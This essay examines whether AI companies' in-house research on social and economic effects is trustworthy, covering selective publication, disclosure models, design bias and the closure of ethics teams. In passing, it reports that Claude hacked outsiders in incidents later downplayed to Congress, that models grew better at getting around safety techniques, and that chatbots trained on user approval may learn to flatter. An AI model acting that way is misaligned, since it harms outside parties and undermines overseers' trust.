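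Cause and effect are even harder to establish. In its June report, Anthropic conceded that "usage data only carries so much information" and linked its usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their careers, but the company could not rule out that enthusiasts simply delegate more. The sample was also very unrepresentative of the workforce. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women.

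Researchers outside AI companies may be better placed to study AI's effect on employment, because they need employment records, which governments and employers have. Humlum and Vestergaard, for example, combined surveys of chatbot use with Danish administrative data on the labour market.

But an AI company can change its product for a random group of users and compare them with the rest, which outsiders usually cannot do. The best example of a company doing this and publishing an awkward result comes from social media.

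### Twitter's experiment on itself

In 2016 Twitter began ranking the posts in users' home feeds by predicted relevance instead of showing the newest first. It kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old system. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) used this control group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, to test whether the ranking favoured one side in politics. All six authors had worked for Twitter, one of them as a paid consultant.

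They took posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries, covering 1 April to 15 August 2020. They then compared the posts' reach in the control group with their reach in a sample of users who had ranked feeds:

*amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw at least one of the posts ÷ share of control users who did) − 1*

A score of 0% means that ranking made no difference to reach, and 100% means that it doubled it.

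In six of the seven countries, ranking helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The exception was Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. In Canada the Conservatives scored 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in Britain the Conservatives scored 176% and Labour 112%. A score of 167% means that if 10% of Canadians in the control group saw a Conservative post on a given day, about 27% of those with ranked feeds did.

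The pattern held for parties but not for individual politicians, whose party did not predict how much they gained from ranking. Huszár and colleagues explain that politicians' audiences overlap, so a party's combined reach can grow by more or less than its members' separate scores suggest. They also found that far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief about social media.

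The researchers acknowledged flaws in the experiment. People in the control group still saw posts that users with ranked feeds had shared, so the measured differences probably understate the true effect. Twitter had also used comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking over the years. In its announcement, Twitter admitted that it had identified what was happening but not why.

Publishing this took some courage. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* contrasted it with how Google and Facebook had treated their own researchers, and noted that any executive could easily have argued against doing the work. But it also said the results were unlikely to bring a full congressional investigation. They were even somewhat useful to Twitter, because they were awkward for American conservatives who claimed the company was suppressing conservatives. Still, nobody outside Twitter could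 have run the experiment, and the company could have withheld the result without anyone noticing. This one case shows that a company can publish such a finding, but not how often companies do.

Outside researchers eventually ran their own experiments. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and used a browser extension to record what appeared in their feeds. Those with the ranked feed adopted more conservative policy priorities, but switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views. In another experiment, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, readers reported that the posts favoured by the ranking made them feel worse about their political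 opponents.

Both went further than Twitter's own study, which measured what people saw but not how it affected their opinions. So the public does not always depend on insiders to learn about a product's effects, but it may have to wait. The results from Gauthier's team appeared ten years after Twitter introduced ranking.

### Why not release the data?

The usual argument against publishing the companies' usage data for everyone to study is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a chat without names in it may still identify its author. Twitter, which had a milder version of the problem, offered other researchers aggregated data on request but thought that sharing the raw data would be "extremely difficult without compromising privacy".

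Even summaries carry some privacy risk. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio running on artificial medical chats and recovered private details in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its real system. In an audit, privacy specialists at Imperial College London could not identify any user from a set of summaries that Anthropic was about to publish. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not rule out their attack.

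Privacy is a good reason to keep raw chats off the internet, but a much weaker reason for the company to choose all the research questions. Anthropic has published aggregated data from its Index since the first paper, and in 2026 it ran outside researchers' questions through its own tool. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic concedes that AI companies' published analyses often answer the companies' own questions rather than those outside researchers would ask.

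Security also justifies withholding some data, though less of it. People could learn from some records how to misuse the models. Before Anthropic shared results with the outside researchers, it removed descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. The removals affected less than 5% of the categories in each study.

Insiders also understand the product better. Requests involving images jumped on ChatGPT in April 2025 because OpenAI had just released a new image generator, and a reader who didn't know that could mistake the jump for a change in users' tastes. A company can solve this by publishing a list of product changes with its data. Experience with the research tools would be harder to share. Anthropic's researchers reword their questions many times over several weeks, but outsiders could not do this in the 2026 trial because each new set of results needed a privacy review.

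Tamkin and colleagues admit that AI companies also face competitive pressure to withhold the data, even when releasing it would serve the public, because rivals could use it to learn about the companies' users. Better privacy technology would not remove that pressure.

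## The case that company research serves the company

Exclusive access to its product lets a company study it early and decide what everyone else learns about it. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, the biologist Joseph Bak-Coleman and three colleagues argue that the public can get a misleading picture of a technology even if every published study of it is honest. They think this has already happened with social media and expect much the same with AI.

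Suppose a company runs ten sound studies of its chatbot. Six have favorable results, four have unfavorable ones, and the company publishes only the six. Each paper would pass a thorough check of its data and methods, but someone who read all six would think better of the chatbot than someone who had read all ten. Peer reviewers could not catch this, because they would never see the other four studies.

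### Burying and selective publication

Withholding a finding is the simplest way to influence the research record and the hardest to detect. Researchers at technology companies usually sign nondisclosure agreements and need permission to publish, so a manager can stop a paper by not approving it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies have to decide whether to withhold findings more often than most companies do, because their products routinely record what users do. A soap manufacturer has to set up a study to learn whether its soap causes rashes, whereas a chatbot company may come across signs of harm while fixing something else.

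A company can also avoid collecting evidence of harm, or delete it. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents and alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They said that Meta deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using the headsets. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Deleting or not collecting such data leaves outsiders knowing less about the risks, whatever the reason.

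Selective publication is milder, since a company only has to release good news more readily than bad. Meta has published research suggesting that features of Facebook help people grieve, improve longevity and well-being, encourage reciprocity, reduce inequality and get voters to the polls. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that all of this may well be true, but they object that the list leaves out most of what could have gone wrong. They see a similar pattern in AI companies' promotion of better crop yields, medical diagnosis and automated scientific discovery.

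Companies can also be selective about which results they publish on their remedies. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. The ban followed a rise in hate speech during protests in 2020, and hate speech then declined across all platforms, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed. They suspect that the ban was the first measure to give good results rather than the first Facebook tried, but nobody can settle this without the company's records.

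Critics also treat leaked documents as a sign that companies have suppressed much more research than has leaked. Leaks are poor evidence of how often companies suppress research, because employees rarely leak documents about papers that were published as planned. AI companies do publish some unwelcome results, such as Anthropic's estimate of how often conversations with Claude risk distorting a user's picture of reality.

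### What to infer from silence

Readers can partly protect themselves by treating a company's silence as evidence, which deserves more weight the more likely the company was to know the answer.

Suppose a product has a 50% chance of causing some harm. The company learns the truth with probability *q*. If it learns that the product is harmless, it publishes, and otherwise it says nothing. It will then be silent whenever the product is harmful, which has a probability of 0.5. It will also be silent when the product is harmless but the company hasn't found out, which has a probability of 0.5 × (1 − *q*). So:

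*chance of harm after silence = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − q))*

If there are 100 such products, 50 of them harmful, and *q* is 0.6, the company learns the truth about 60 products, 30 harmful and 30 harmless. It announces the 30 harmless ones and says nothing about the other 70, of which 50, or 71%, are harmful.

| Chance that the company knows (*q*) | Chance of harm after silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
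| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 91% |
| 1 | 100% |

A trusting reader who ignored the silence would put the chance of harm at 50% for each of the 70 products and expect 35 to be harmful, when the correct figure is 50. A sceptical reader who used the formula would get the total right but could not tell which of the 70 were harmful, although the company would know that 30 of them were.

The bottom row of the table is a simple case of a well-known result in economics. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a seller who can hide facts about a product but cannot lie about them, and a buyer who can tell when the seller is hiding something. Under those conditions, the seller reveals everything that matters to the buyer's decision. Milgrom's proof starts from the fact that the seller can always show all the facts, and so never leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than they justify.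 A rational buyer's opinions are right on average, so if they are never too low, they are never too high either, and the seller gains nothing by hiding anything.

The buyer in the model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", an assumption that Milgrom called extreme. Readers of an AI company's research can't verify such a statement, so the model isn't a good reason to dismiss worries about buried research.

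*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's earnings. In one, investors don't know whether the manager has learned anything, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news, as in the middle rows of the table. At *q* = 0.6, a company that admitted to a harm would raise a sceptical reader's estimate of the probability of harm from 71% to 100%, so it does better to keep quiet. It has a further reason to do so if the finding would also reduce its sales.

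Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The seller can then present the most favourable ones, and even a suspicious buyer never hears the rest. A legislator who reads three of a company's twenty findings is in much the same position.

For AI companies, *q* varies a lot by subject. Anthropic could easily use Clio to check how often users seem to depend on Claude emotionally. If it published a great deal about how people use Claude but nothing about emotional dependence, readers would have some reason to be suspicious. They would have much less reason if it published nothing about the national unemployment rate, because chat records don't show who has lost a job.

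The formula overstates how suspicious silence is, because it assumes that the company publishes every reassuring result. Researchers leave many of those unpublished because they are dull or because nobody has time to write them up. The formula also shows why a company might prefer not to investigate. If readers believe that *q* is zero, silence does the company no harm.

### Design bias

Before they have a result, researchers choose a question, a group of people to study, a period, something to measure and a standard of evidence. Reasonable people make these choices differently, so a researcher who hopes for a particular answer can make choices that favor it without breaking any rules.

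Bak-Coleman and colleagues' best example is that Meta used a more lenient standard of evidence than usual in research on its benefits to well-being. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its *p*-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. Meta used a limit of 0.1.

Meta's studies with outside academics of possible harms around the 2020 US election used a stricter standard. One found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% after people stopped using the platform, which suggests that the platform may have been shifting votes. The *p*-value was 0.015, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. It rose to 0.076 after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, and they reported that the effect was not significant.

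The correction was good practice, because researchers who test 20 outcomes when none of the effects is real should still expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to the inconsistent standards. By the standard Meta used for well-being, the effect on votes would have counted as real even after the correction.

The two results came from different projects, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone chose a threshold to suit Meta. It still matters, because a reader who sees only the conclusions may not realise that Meta's benefits had to pass an easier test than its possible harms.

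The choice of experiment can matter more than the statistics. Almost all potential participants in a study of social media already use it, so researchers often ask them to give it up for a few weeks. If polarisation or depression builds up over years of use, a short break may not reverse it. Participants also still live among users, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers.

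Research on AI at work has a similar problem. An AI company could give half of a firm's staff a chatbot for a month and measure how much faster they finished their reports. The experiment would be sound, but it would not show whether the firm hired fewer trainees two years later.

Researchers also choose what to count. Twitter studied whether user-written notes correcting false posts reduced the spread of those posts. It measured engagement only after a note had appeared and found a meaningful reduction, but most of the sharing had already happened by then. If the researchers had counted all the sharing, they would have reached a very different conclusion about how well the notes worked.

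Scientists try to limit this kind of freedom by publishing their plans before they collect data. A company can get around this safeguard, even without meaning to deceive anyone, by trying several designs privately and then publishing a plan for the one that worked best.

Academic research is also subject to design bias. Academics need striking results for their careers, and a finding of harm may get them more attention than a finding of no effect. But a company's researchers, unlike academics, all work for the same employer, so errors in company research are more likely to be in the same direction.

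### Choosing the researchers

A company can also change what a field appears to have found without influencing a single study.

Imagine 100 laboratories that each publish ten studies on whether chatbots make people lonelier. Fifty of them follow people for several years, and 60% of their studies find harm. The other 50 run short experiments, and 30% of those find harm. Of the 1,000 studies, 450, or 45%, find harm.

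A chatbot company then gives the laboratories that run short experiments enough money to double their output to 1,000 studies, of which 300 find harm. The laboratories that run long studies still find harm in 300 of their 500 studies. Across the field, 600 of 1,500 studies find harm, or 40%. No laboratory has cheated or changed its methods, and chatbots are no safer than before.

The effect can compound. If universities hire researchers in proportion to how much their laboratories publish, two thirds of the next generation of laboratories will run short experiments. If the company then doubles those laboratories' output again, the share of studies that find harm drops to 36%.

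In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) used formal models and the history of medicine to argue that industry money can bias a scientific community without corrupting anyone in it. This process, industrial selection, requires only that the community use a variety of methods and reward merit, both of which are normally good.

Holman and Bruner also warn that independent funding, the obvious remedy, can worsen the bias unless it comes with additional restrictions. This might happen, for instance, if a public agency awarded grants by the number of papers published. In the example, such an agency would send two thirds of its money to the laboratories that the company had already favoured.

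This argument holds whether or not the long studies are right. If short experiments are the better method, the company has moved the field closer to the truth. But if it chose them because it liked their results, the fall from 45% to 40% reflects the company's preferences and gives readers no new evidence about loneliness.

AI companies can select researchers directly by hiring them, but it is less clear which way this would bias the results. A company that expects AI to transform the economy will probably prefer economists who take that idea seriously, and some of them may predict mass unemployment. Such hiring might lead the company's research to overestimate AI's effects, both good and bad, rather than make AI look harmless.

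### Pointing to other causes

Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. Inactivity does contribute to obesity, but the research, which may be excellent, draws attention away from sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction" and say companies often use it to shift blame from a product's design to its users.

They see the same pattern in research on social media. Facebook produced a study arguing that users were more responsible for polarisation than its algorithm was. More recent industry research has suggested that some of social media's harm comes from people's negative attitudes towards it. Google, Facebook and Twitter have all funded or assisted research on labels and other "nudges" that discourage users from sharing undesirable posts.

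An AI company might fund research on how loneliness drives people to chatbots but neglect whether its own chatbot flatters users to keep them talking. It might also study how office workers can retrain, but not which of its products make retraining necessary.

The focus on users rather than the product is the hardest part of the argument to test, because most harms have several causes and somebody ought to study each of them. Outside researchers also study users, partly because they can see what people post but not how the ranking system works, so the focus isn't always the company's doing. The evidence would be stronger if a company could easily vary its product's design but never published a study that did so. Twitter did publish such a study, the 2021 experiment on political posts, which examined the algorithm rather than its users.

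### What companies and their employees could lose

These mechanisms matter only if someone has a reason to use them, knowingly or not. AI companies have several.

- Unwelcome findings can reduce sales. According to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from 144% in the second. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it can hardly afford for customers to lose interest.
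- Evidence of harm can lead to regulation that makes a product less profitable or bans some uses of it.
- People who sue a company can use its own research to argue that it knew about a danger. This gives lawyers a reason to discourage the research itself, as well as its publication.
- Researchers who want a promotion need the goodwill of managers, who may have any of these worries.

Many employees also own part of the company. Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91 for these options. Investors in Anthropic's November 2026 share sale paid $83 a share, so the average option was worth about $80.

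Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined stake of about 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages almost $44 million each, but the early employees have far more than the others. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees had over $10 million, and that 600 of the earliest had over $100 million.

An employee with $10 million in shares loses $100,000 if the price falls by 1%. But an economics paper will seldom move such a large company's share price that much, so owning shares probably gives nobody a strong reason to suppress a particular paper. It more likely influences research by giving authors, reviewers and the reviewers' managers a general hope that the company does well. According to Dina, employees could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth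 still depended on the price.

Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute, held about 242 million Anthropic shares in September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They were worth $14.3 billion at the price in the last private funding round and would have been worth about $20 billion at $83 a share. He may have sold some, since the company listed all seven co-founders as sellers. The co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, which greatly reduces what Clark stands to gain personally, but someone who plans to give away billions of dollars still has a reason to care about the amount.

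Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, but its founders and employees have the most money at risk, and on Mowshowitz's reading they can together overrule the trustees.

OpenAI's employees also receive equity, but no public filing like Anthropic's has been available for working out their stakes. That may change, since lawyers were already working on a share sale in September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* The interests at Google DeepMind are more complicated because Google owns about 14% of Anthropic. A DeepMind economist who finds that Claude is bad for workers could hurt one of Google's investments as well as a competitor.

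A company that sells shares to the public also has to disclose some bad news, because it must warn investors about serious risks to its business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to such warnings. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

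Readers disagreed about how candid the warnings were. Nolan thought they were perhaps the wildest any company had made before going public, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger quite a lot. The warnings exist to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. If Claude lowered the wages of people who had never used it, Anthropic would have to tell investors only if the effect threatened the company's business.

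### Does a company's reputation keep it honest?

Defenders of company research can reply that the example with *q* covers only a single decision about whether to publish. A company with a permanent research unit publishes year after year, and if it buries one finding and people find out, they may stop believing all the others. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out the same gap in the standard economic models, which cover a single piece of news, although a real manager deciding whether to disclose something must also consider what there might be to disclose later.

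There is some evidence that AI companies will give up money for their principles or reputation. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, published a list of Anthropic's failings. Dario Amodei replied with a list of decisions that he said had been commercially costly. They included supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was very unpopular; delaying the release of the Mythos model; and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left it little choice.

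Almost none of the decisions on Amodei's list involved publishing an unwelcome finding. The closest was Anthropic's practice of releasing extensive reports on its models. One of Calvin's complaints concerned candour more directly. Anthropic had written to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, blaming a misconfiguration rather than the model's goals, and later retreated from what the letter said. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

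The argument from reputation works when a company expects to lose more from being caught than it gains from hiding a result. If hiding a study saves it $10 million and exposure would cost it $200 million, it should publish as long as the chance of exposure is above 5%. That chance is fairly high for research that other people can repeat. If an AI company made an implausible claim about unemployment in Denmark, economists with access to Danish employment records would soon challenge it.

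Exposure is much less likely for studies of usage data, because nobody else has the data and a buried study may come to light only if an employee leaks it. So reputation is weakest as a safeguard for the research that only the company can do, which is also the research that defenders of these units value most.

A company caught suppressing research may also face only a small penalty. Governments and academics may care a great deal about whether its research is trustworthy, but a business that buys Claude to write software may not. And the manager who blocks a paper might have left by the time anyone finds out, leaving the company's future researchers to deal with the consequences.

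A company can build trust by publishing embarrassing but survivable findings, as Twitter did, and still withhold one that threatens its main product. Readers who have seen it publish bad news will then be less suspicious when it publishes nothing.

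## The case against separating social research from model building

An AI company could publish all its researchers' findings, including damaging ones, and still train and sell its models as before. Some critics therefore think the main problem with a separate research unit is its lack of influence rather than bias, because the unit studies AI's effects on people while others decide what to train and when to release it.

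Much of the problem is that separate research teams find social harms late. Developers shape a chatbot's manner during training, by rewarding some answers and discouraging others. If they reward the answers that users like best, the chatbot may learn to flatter people. Researchers who rely on usage data can spot this only after the release, when customers are used to the product and the developers are busy with the next one. A social scientist who helped choose the rewards might have caught it earlier, when it was easy to fix. Having a separate unit may also lead engineers to assume that social effects are somebody else's job.

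The argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. A company can make its chatbot less flattering, but it has far less control over whether an accounting firm uses the chatbot to train junior staff or to avoid hiring any. A study of the firm's choice may be more useful to a labour ministry than to the people who build the model.

### What ethics staff have reported

Most of the evidence comes from three interview studies, published between 2019 and 2023, of people who worked on ethics or "responsible AI" at technology companies. The studies are now dated, and much of the interviewees' work concerned unfair algorithms rather than chatbots or AI's effects on jobs. But like today's impact researchers, the interviewees worked in small groups that had difficulty influencing companies in a hurry to release products.

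For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. Nearly all the interviewees cited outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. They often struggled to work out where ethics belonged in the hierarchy, and whether to report to an executive who looks inward, such as the chief technical officer, or one who deals with the outside world, such as the chief lawyer. A senior research manager said colleagues would ignore an ethics process that got in their way and added nothing, because nobody required them to follow it.

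Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Fourteen of them worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did so as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most described employers that acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. Some got their colleagues' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out. In the ideal future most of them imagined, reviews would be compulsory before the release of any new feature. Several groups at a related workshop wanted people at many levels of the company to have the power to veto an AI system, with nobody able to overrule them.

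For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined because of nondisclosure agreements. The interviewees described three main obstacles.

- Launch dates came first. Product managers controlled the time and money, and often asked for ethics advice only after they had trained a model and were about to release it. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage.
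- Companies rewarded what they could count. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to look for proof that it would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. The intern never saw evidence that strong.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships on which ethics staff relied. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

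Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. The sample is tiny, but the answers are consistent with the concern that separate teams go unnoticed.

These studies can't show that integration works better, because none of them compared integrated teams with separate ones or checked the interviewees' accounts against company records. Rakova and colleagues left out people whose jobs were only research, so their interviewees were more like product reviewers than like economists at the Anthropic Institute. Some of the researchers also had a stake in the industry. Google employed one of Ali's co-authors, and Spotify and the consulting firm Accenture employed some of Rakova's.

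*Owning Ethics* also contains a warning for people who favour integration. Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics staff often defended their work by saying it led to better products, and feared that this would limit what counted as an ethical problem. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them improve the product instead. That is a sensible way to get a biased face-recognition system fixed, but it would do little for trainees whose employer replaces them with a chatbot, because the employer would consider a chatbot that can replace them a better product.

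### A finding that changed a product

Twitter once used an algorithm to crop photos, and users noticed that it seemed to favour white faces. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, led Twitter's Machine Learning, Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team. The team found evidence of racial bias in the algorithm, and Twitter stopped using it, according to Gizmodo (2022). *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter’s ‘Ethical AI’ Team* reports that Twitter also let the team publish the details, which was unusual.

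Users had already discovered the problem, but the researchers deserve credit for turning the complaint into documented evidence, which probably helped whoever inside Twitter wanted to drop the algorithm. No one can tell whether Twitter would have dropped it anyway to end the criticism. The algorithm was probably also easy to give up. Twitter kept its ranking of posts, which must have mattered far more to its business, even after its own 2021 study found that the ranking mostly favoured the political right.

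Staff and management at Microsoft disagreed about whether research had changed a product. In 2022 the company's ethics and society team tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team found that a prompt containing little more than an artist's name could produce images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before releasing the tool in the first few countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before the launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes.

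The team's memo warned of damage to Microsoft's brand and of "negative PR", as well as harm to artists. The team seems to have written for readers who would act on a business risk, much as the interviewees in the earlier studies had learned to do.

Anthropic's use of Clio against spam is a clearer example of research that led to a change, because the research itself found the problem. But removing spammers was also in Anthropic's interest. Stronger evidence would be a finding that led a company to give up a profitable feature before anyone outside had complained, and none of these cases provides that.

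### Five teams that closed

Twitter closed its META team in November 2022, less than two years after forming it. Four other teams doing related work closed between 2023 and 2026.

- **Twitter's META team (2022).** Elon Musk bought the company and dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees, including everyone on the team except one person. Musk said there was no choice when Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2022), in *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs*. That was the reason for the layoffs as a whole, and Musk gave no details of the losses.
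- **Microsoft's ethics and society team (2023).** The team had about 30 people in 2020, seven after a reorganisation in October 2022 and none after March 2023, as Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports. The vice president in charge told staff that the work was moving into the product teams. He also told them that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the company, and said its overall investment in such work was growing.
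- **Meta's Responsible AI team (2023).** Meta moved most of the team to its generative AI division. Computing's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team* quotes the stated aim as "proximity to core product development".
- **OpenAI's AGI Readiness team (2024).** Miles Brundage announced the closure of this team when he resigned as its leader. The statement from OpenAI that Meyer quotes gave no reason for it. Some of the team's projects were to go to another team, called Mission Alignment, according to beecom.pages.dev's *OpenAI Exodus Continues AGI Readiness Advisor Miles Brundage Resigns*.
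- **OpenAI's Mission Alignment team (2026).** OpenAI had set up this team in 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. It moved all seven members to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports. OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation", according to Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*.

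Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, did not stay long in his new post. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he had left by August and that OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had also left after less than a year.

Microsoft and Meta both used the argument for integration to defend their decisions. This should worry people who make that argument in good faith. A social scientist who joins a product team may gain a say in the design, or may end up as the only person on the team concerned about social effects, working for a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. An announcement that a company is moving its experts closer to the product is consistent with either outcome. A former Microsoft employee said that product staff often couldn't see how the company's general principles applied to their work, and that the ethics and society team had existed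 to show them.

Working closely with product teams did not save Twitter's META team, which had moved out of what TechPoint calls the company's "research silo" before Musk closed it.

Five closures don't show how often such teams close, since nobody has counted the ones that survived, such as Anthropic's Societal Impacts team. The list is also weak evidence about economic research, because only AGI Readiness is known to have included economists, and OpenAI kept that part of the team. Closures and upheaval aren't limited to social research either. Axios cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models, whose work is much closer to model building, were in the middle of a messy reorganisation.

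### Posts that connect research to products

Anthropic and OpenAI have both created jobs that link the study of AI's effects to decisions about products.

Zoë Hitzig's role at the Anthropic Institute goes furthest, on paper, in joining social research to model building, because it connects economic research to the training of models and not just to their use. She is due to become an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy's *Zoë Hitzig*, so Anthropic may soon have to replace her. Anthropic has not said whether the developers must consult her, or what happens if they disagree with her.

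Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the idea that people can steer innovation, for example towards technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that his team wanted to test whether the company could put this into practice. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

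The economist Jason Furman, who chaired the event, asked whether an AI model that replaced his research assistant would count as helping a worker or displacing one. McCrory said it would do both, because Furman would get more done and the assistant would lose the work.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train a model to complement workers. Developers need something to measure, and the obvious source is people's conversations with the model. Furman's conversations would look like a success, since he would be asking questions, improving drafts and making the decisions himself. The assistant would not appear in them, so Anthropic would need outside data, such as universities' employment records, to measure the loss.

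McCrory also expects AI to widen inequality, because the people who adopt it tend to be well paid. If he is right about who adopts it, even a model trained to be excellent at complementing its users would mostly complement people with high incomes, because training would not change who the users are.

He described a broader aim of helping Anthropic understand the trade-offs between public benefit and commercial interests in its own decisions. Critics of separate units want something close to this, though an adviser who explains a trade-off does not make the decision. Commercial interests can also influence the research. Anthropic has advertised for economists whose research would inform its "internal business and product decisions" as well as public policy. Such an economist might persuade the company to avoid a harm, or help it find out which occupations would pay most for Claude.

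OpenAI has put some of its social research in Product Policy, the team that writes and enforces the rules for using ChatGPT and its other products. It has advertised for a *Mixed Methods UX Researcher, Product Policy*, who would use data on users' behaviour to set the team's priorities and define "north star" metrics, the few numbers by which the team judges its success. An interviewee in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* was once advised that getting the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as a north star would change everything. The metrics in OpenAI's advertisement are for the policy team, however, and a chief executive may care more about subscriber numbers.

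In another advertisement for a Product Policy researcher, OpenAI says a background in social science, economics or psychology would suit the job. A third post, in its Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships, involves bringing independent outside experts into decisions about products and policies.

Researchers in Product Policy are well placed to change what OpenAI allows people to do with a model, but probably less able to change the model itself. OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* describes a post closer to that work, in Safety Systems, the group that checks whether models are safe to release. The research covers how the public could help choose a model's values, and what happens when people treat AI as if it were human. The team tries to turn vague policy problems into technical ones that engineers can work on. This is useful when it succeeds, but some problems lose much of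 their meaning when they are made technical. Engineers who spoke to ethics staff about fairness often wanted to know what score would be good enough, and nobody could tell them, though it would be even harder to say how many lost jobs are acceptable.

Job advertisements show what a company wants from a post, not what happens when the person in it recommends delaying a launch.

### Can one unit have both influence and independence?

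A researcher who works with the developers learns about a model early enough to change it. But the researcher will also want to stay on good terms with them, and may judge their work less impartially as a result.

Suppose an economist persuades Anthropic to train Claude to explain its reasoning to junior staff, in the hope that they will learn more and keep their jobs. A year later, the Institute studies whether the change worked. The economist knows more about it than anyone else, but also has a personal reason to hope for a good result, even without owning shares. A separate team would have less at stake but would probably understand the training less well.

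Researchers who work closely with model builders also learn confidential information. Those who see plans for unreleased models will know things that no sensible company would let them publish, so a rule giving researchers the right to publish would need an exception for this information. The exception would cover more for better-informed researchers.

People outside a company face a similar choice. When Brundage left OpenAI, it offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his independent work. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. He still urged people to work at OpenAI, arguing that what employees do and say shapes its culture.

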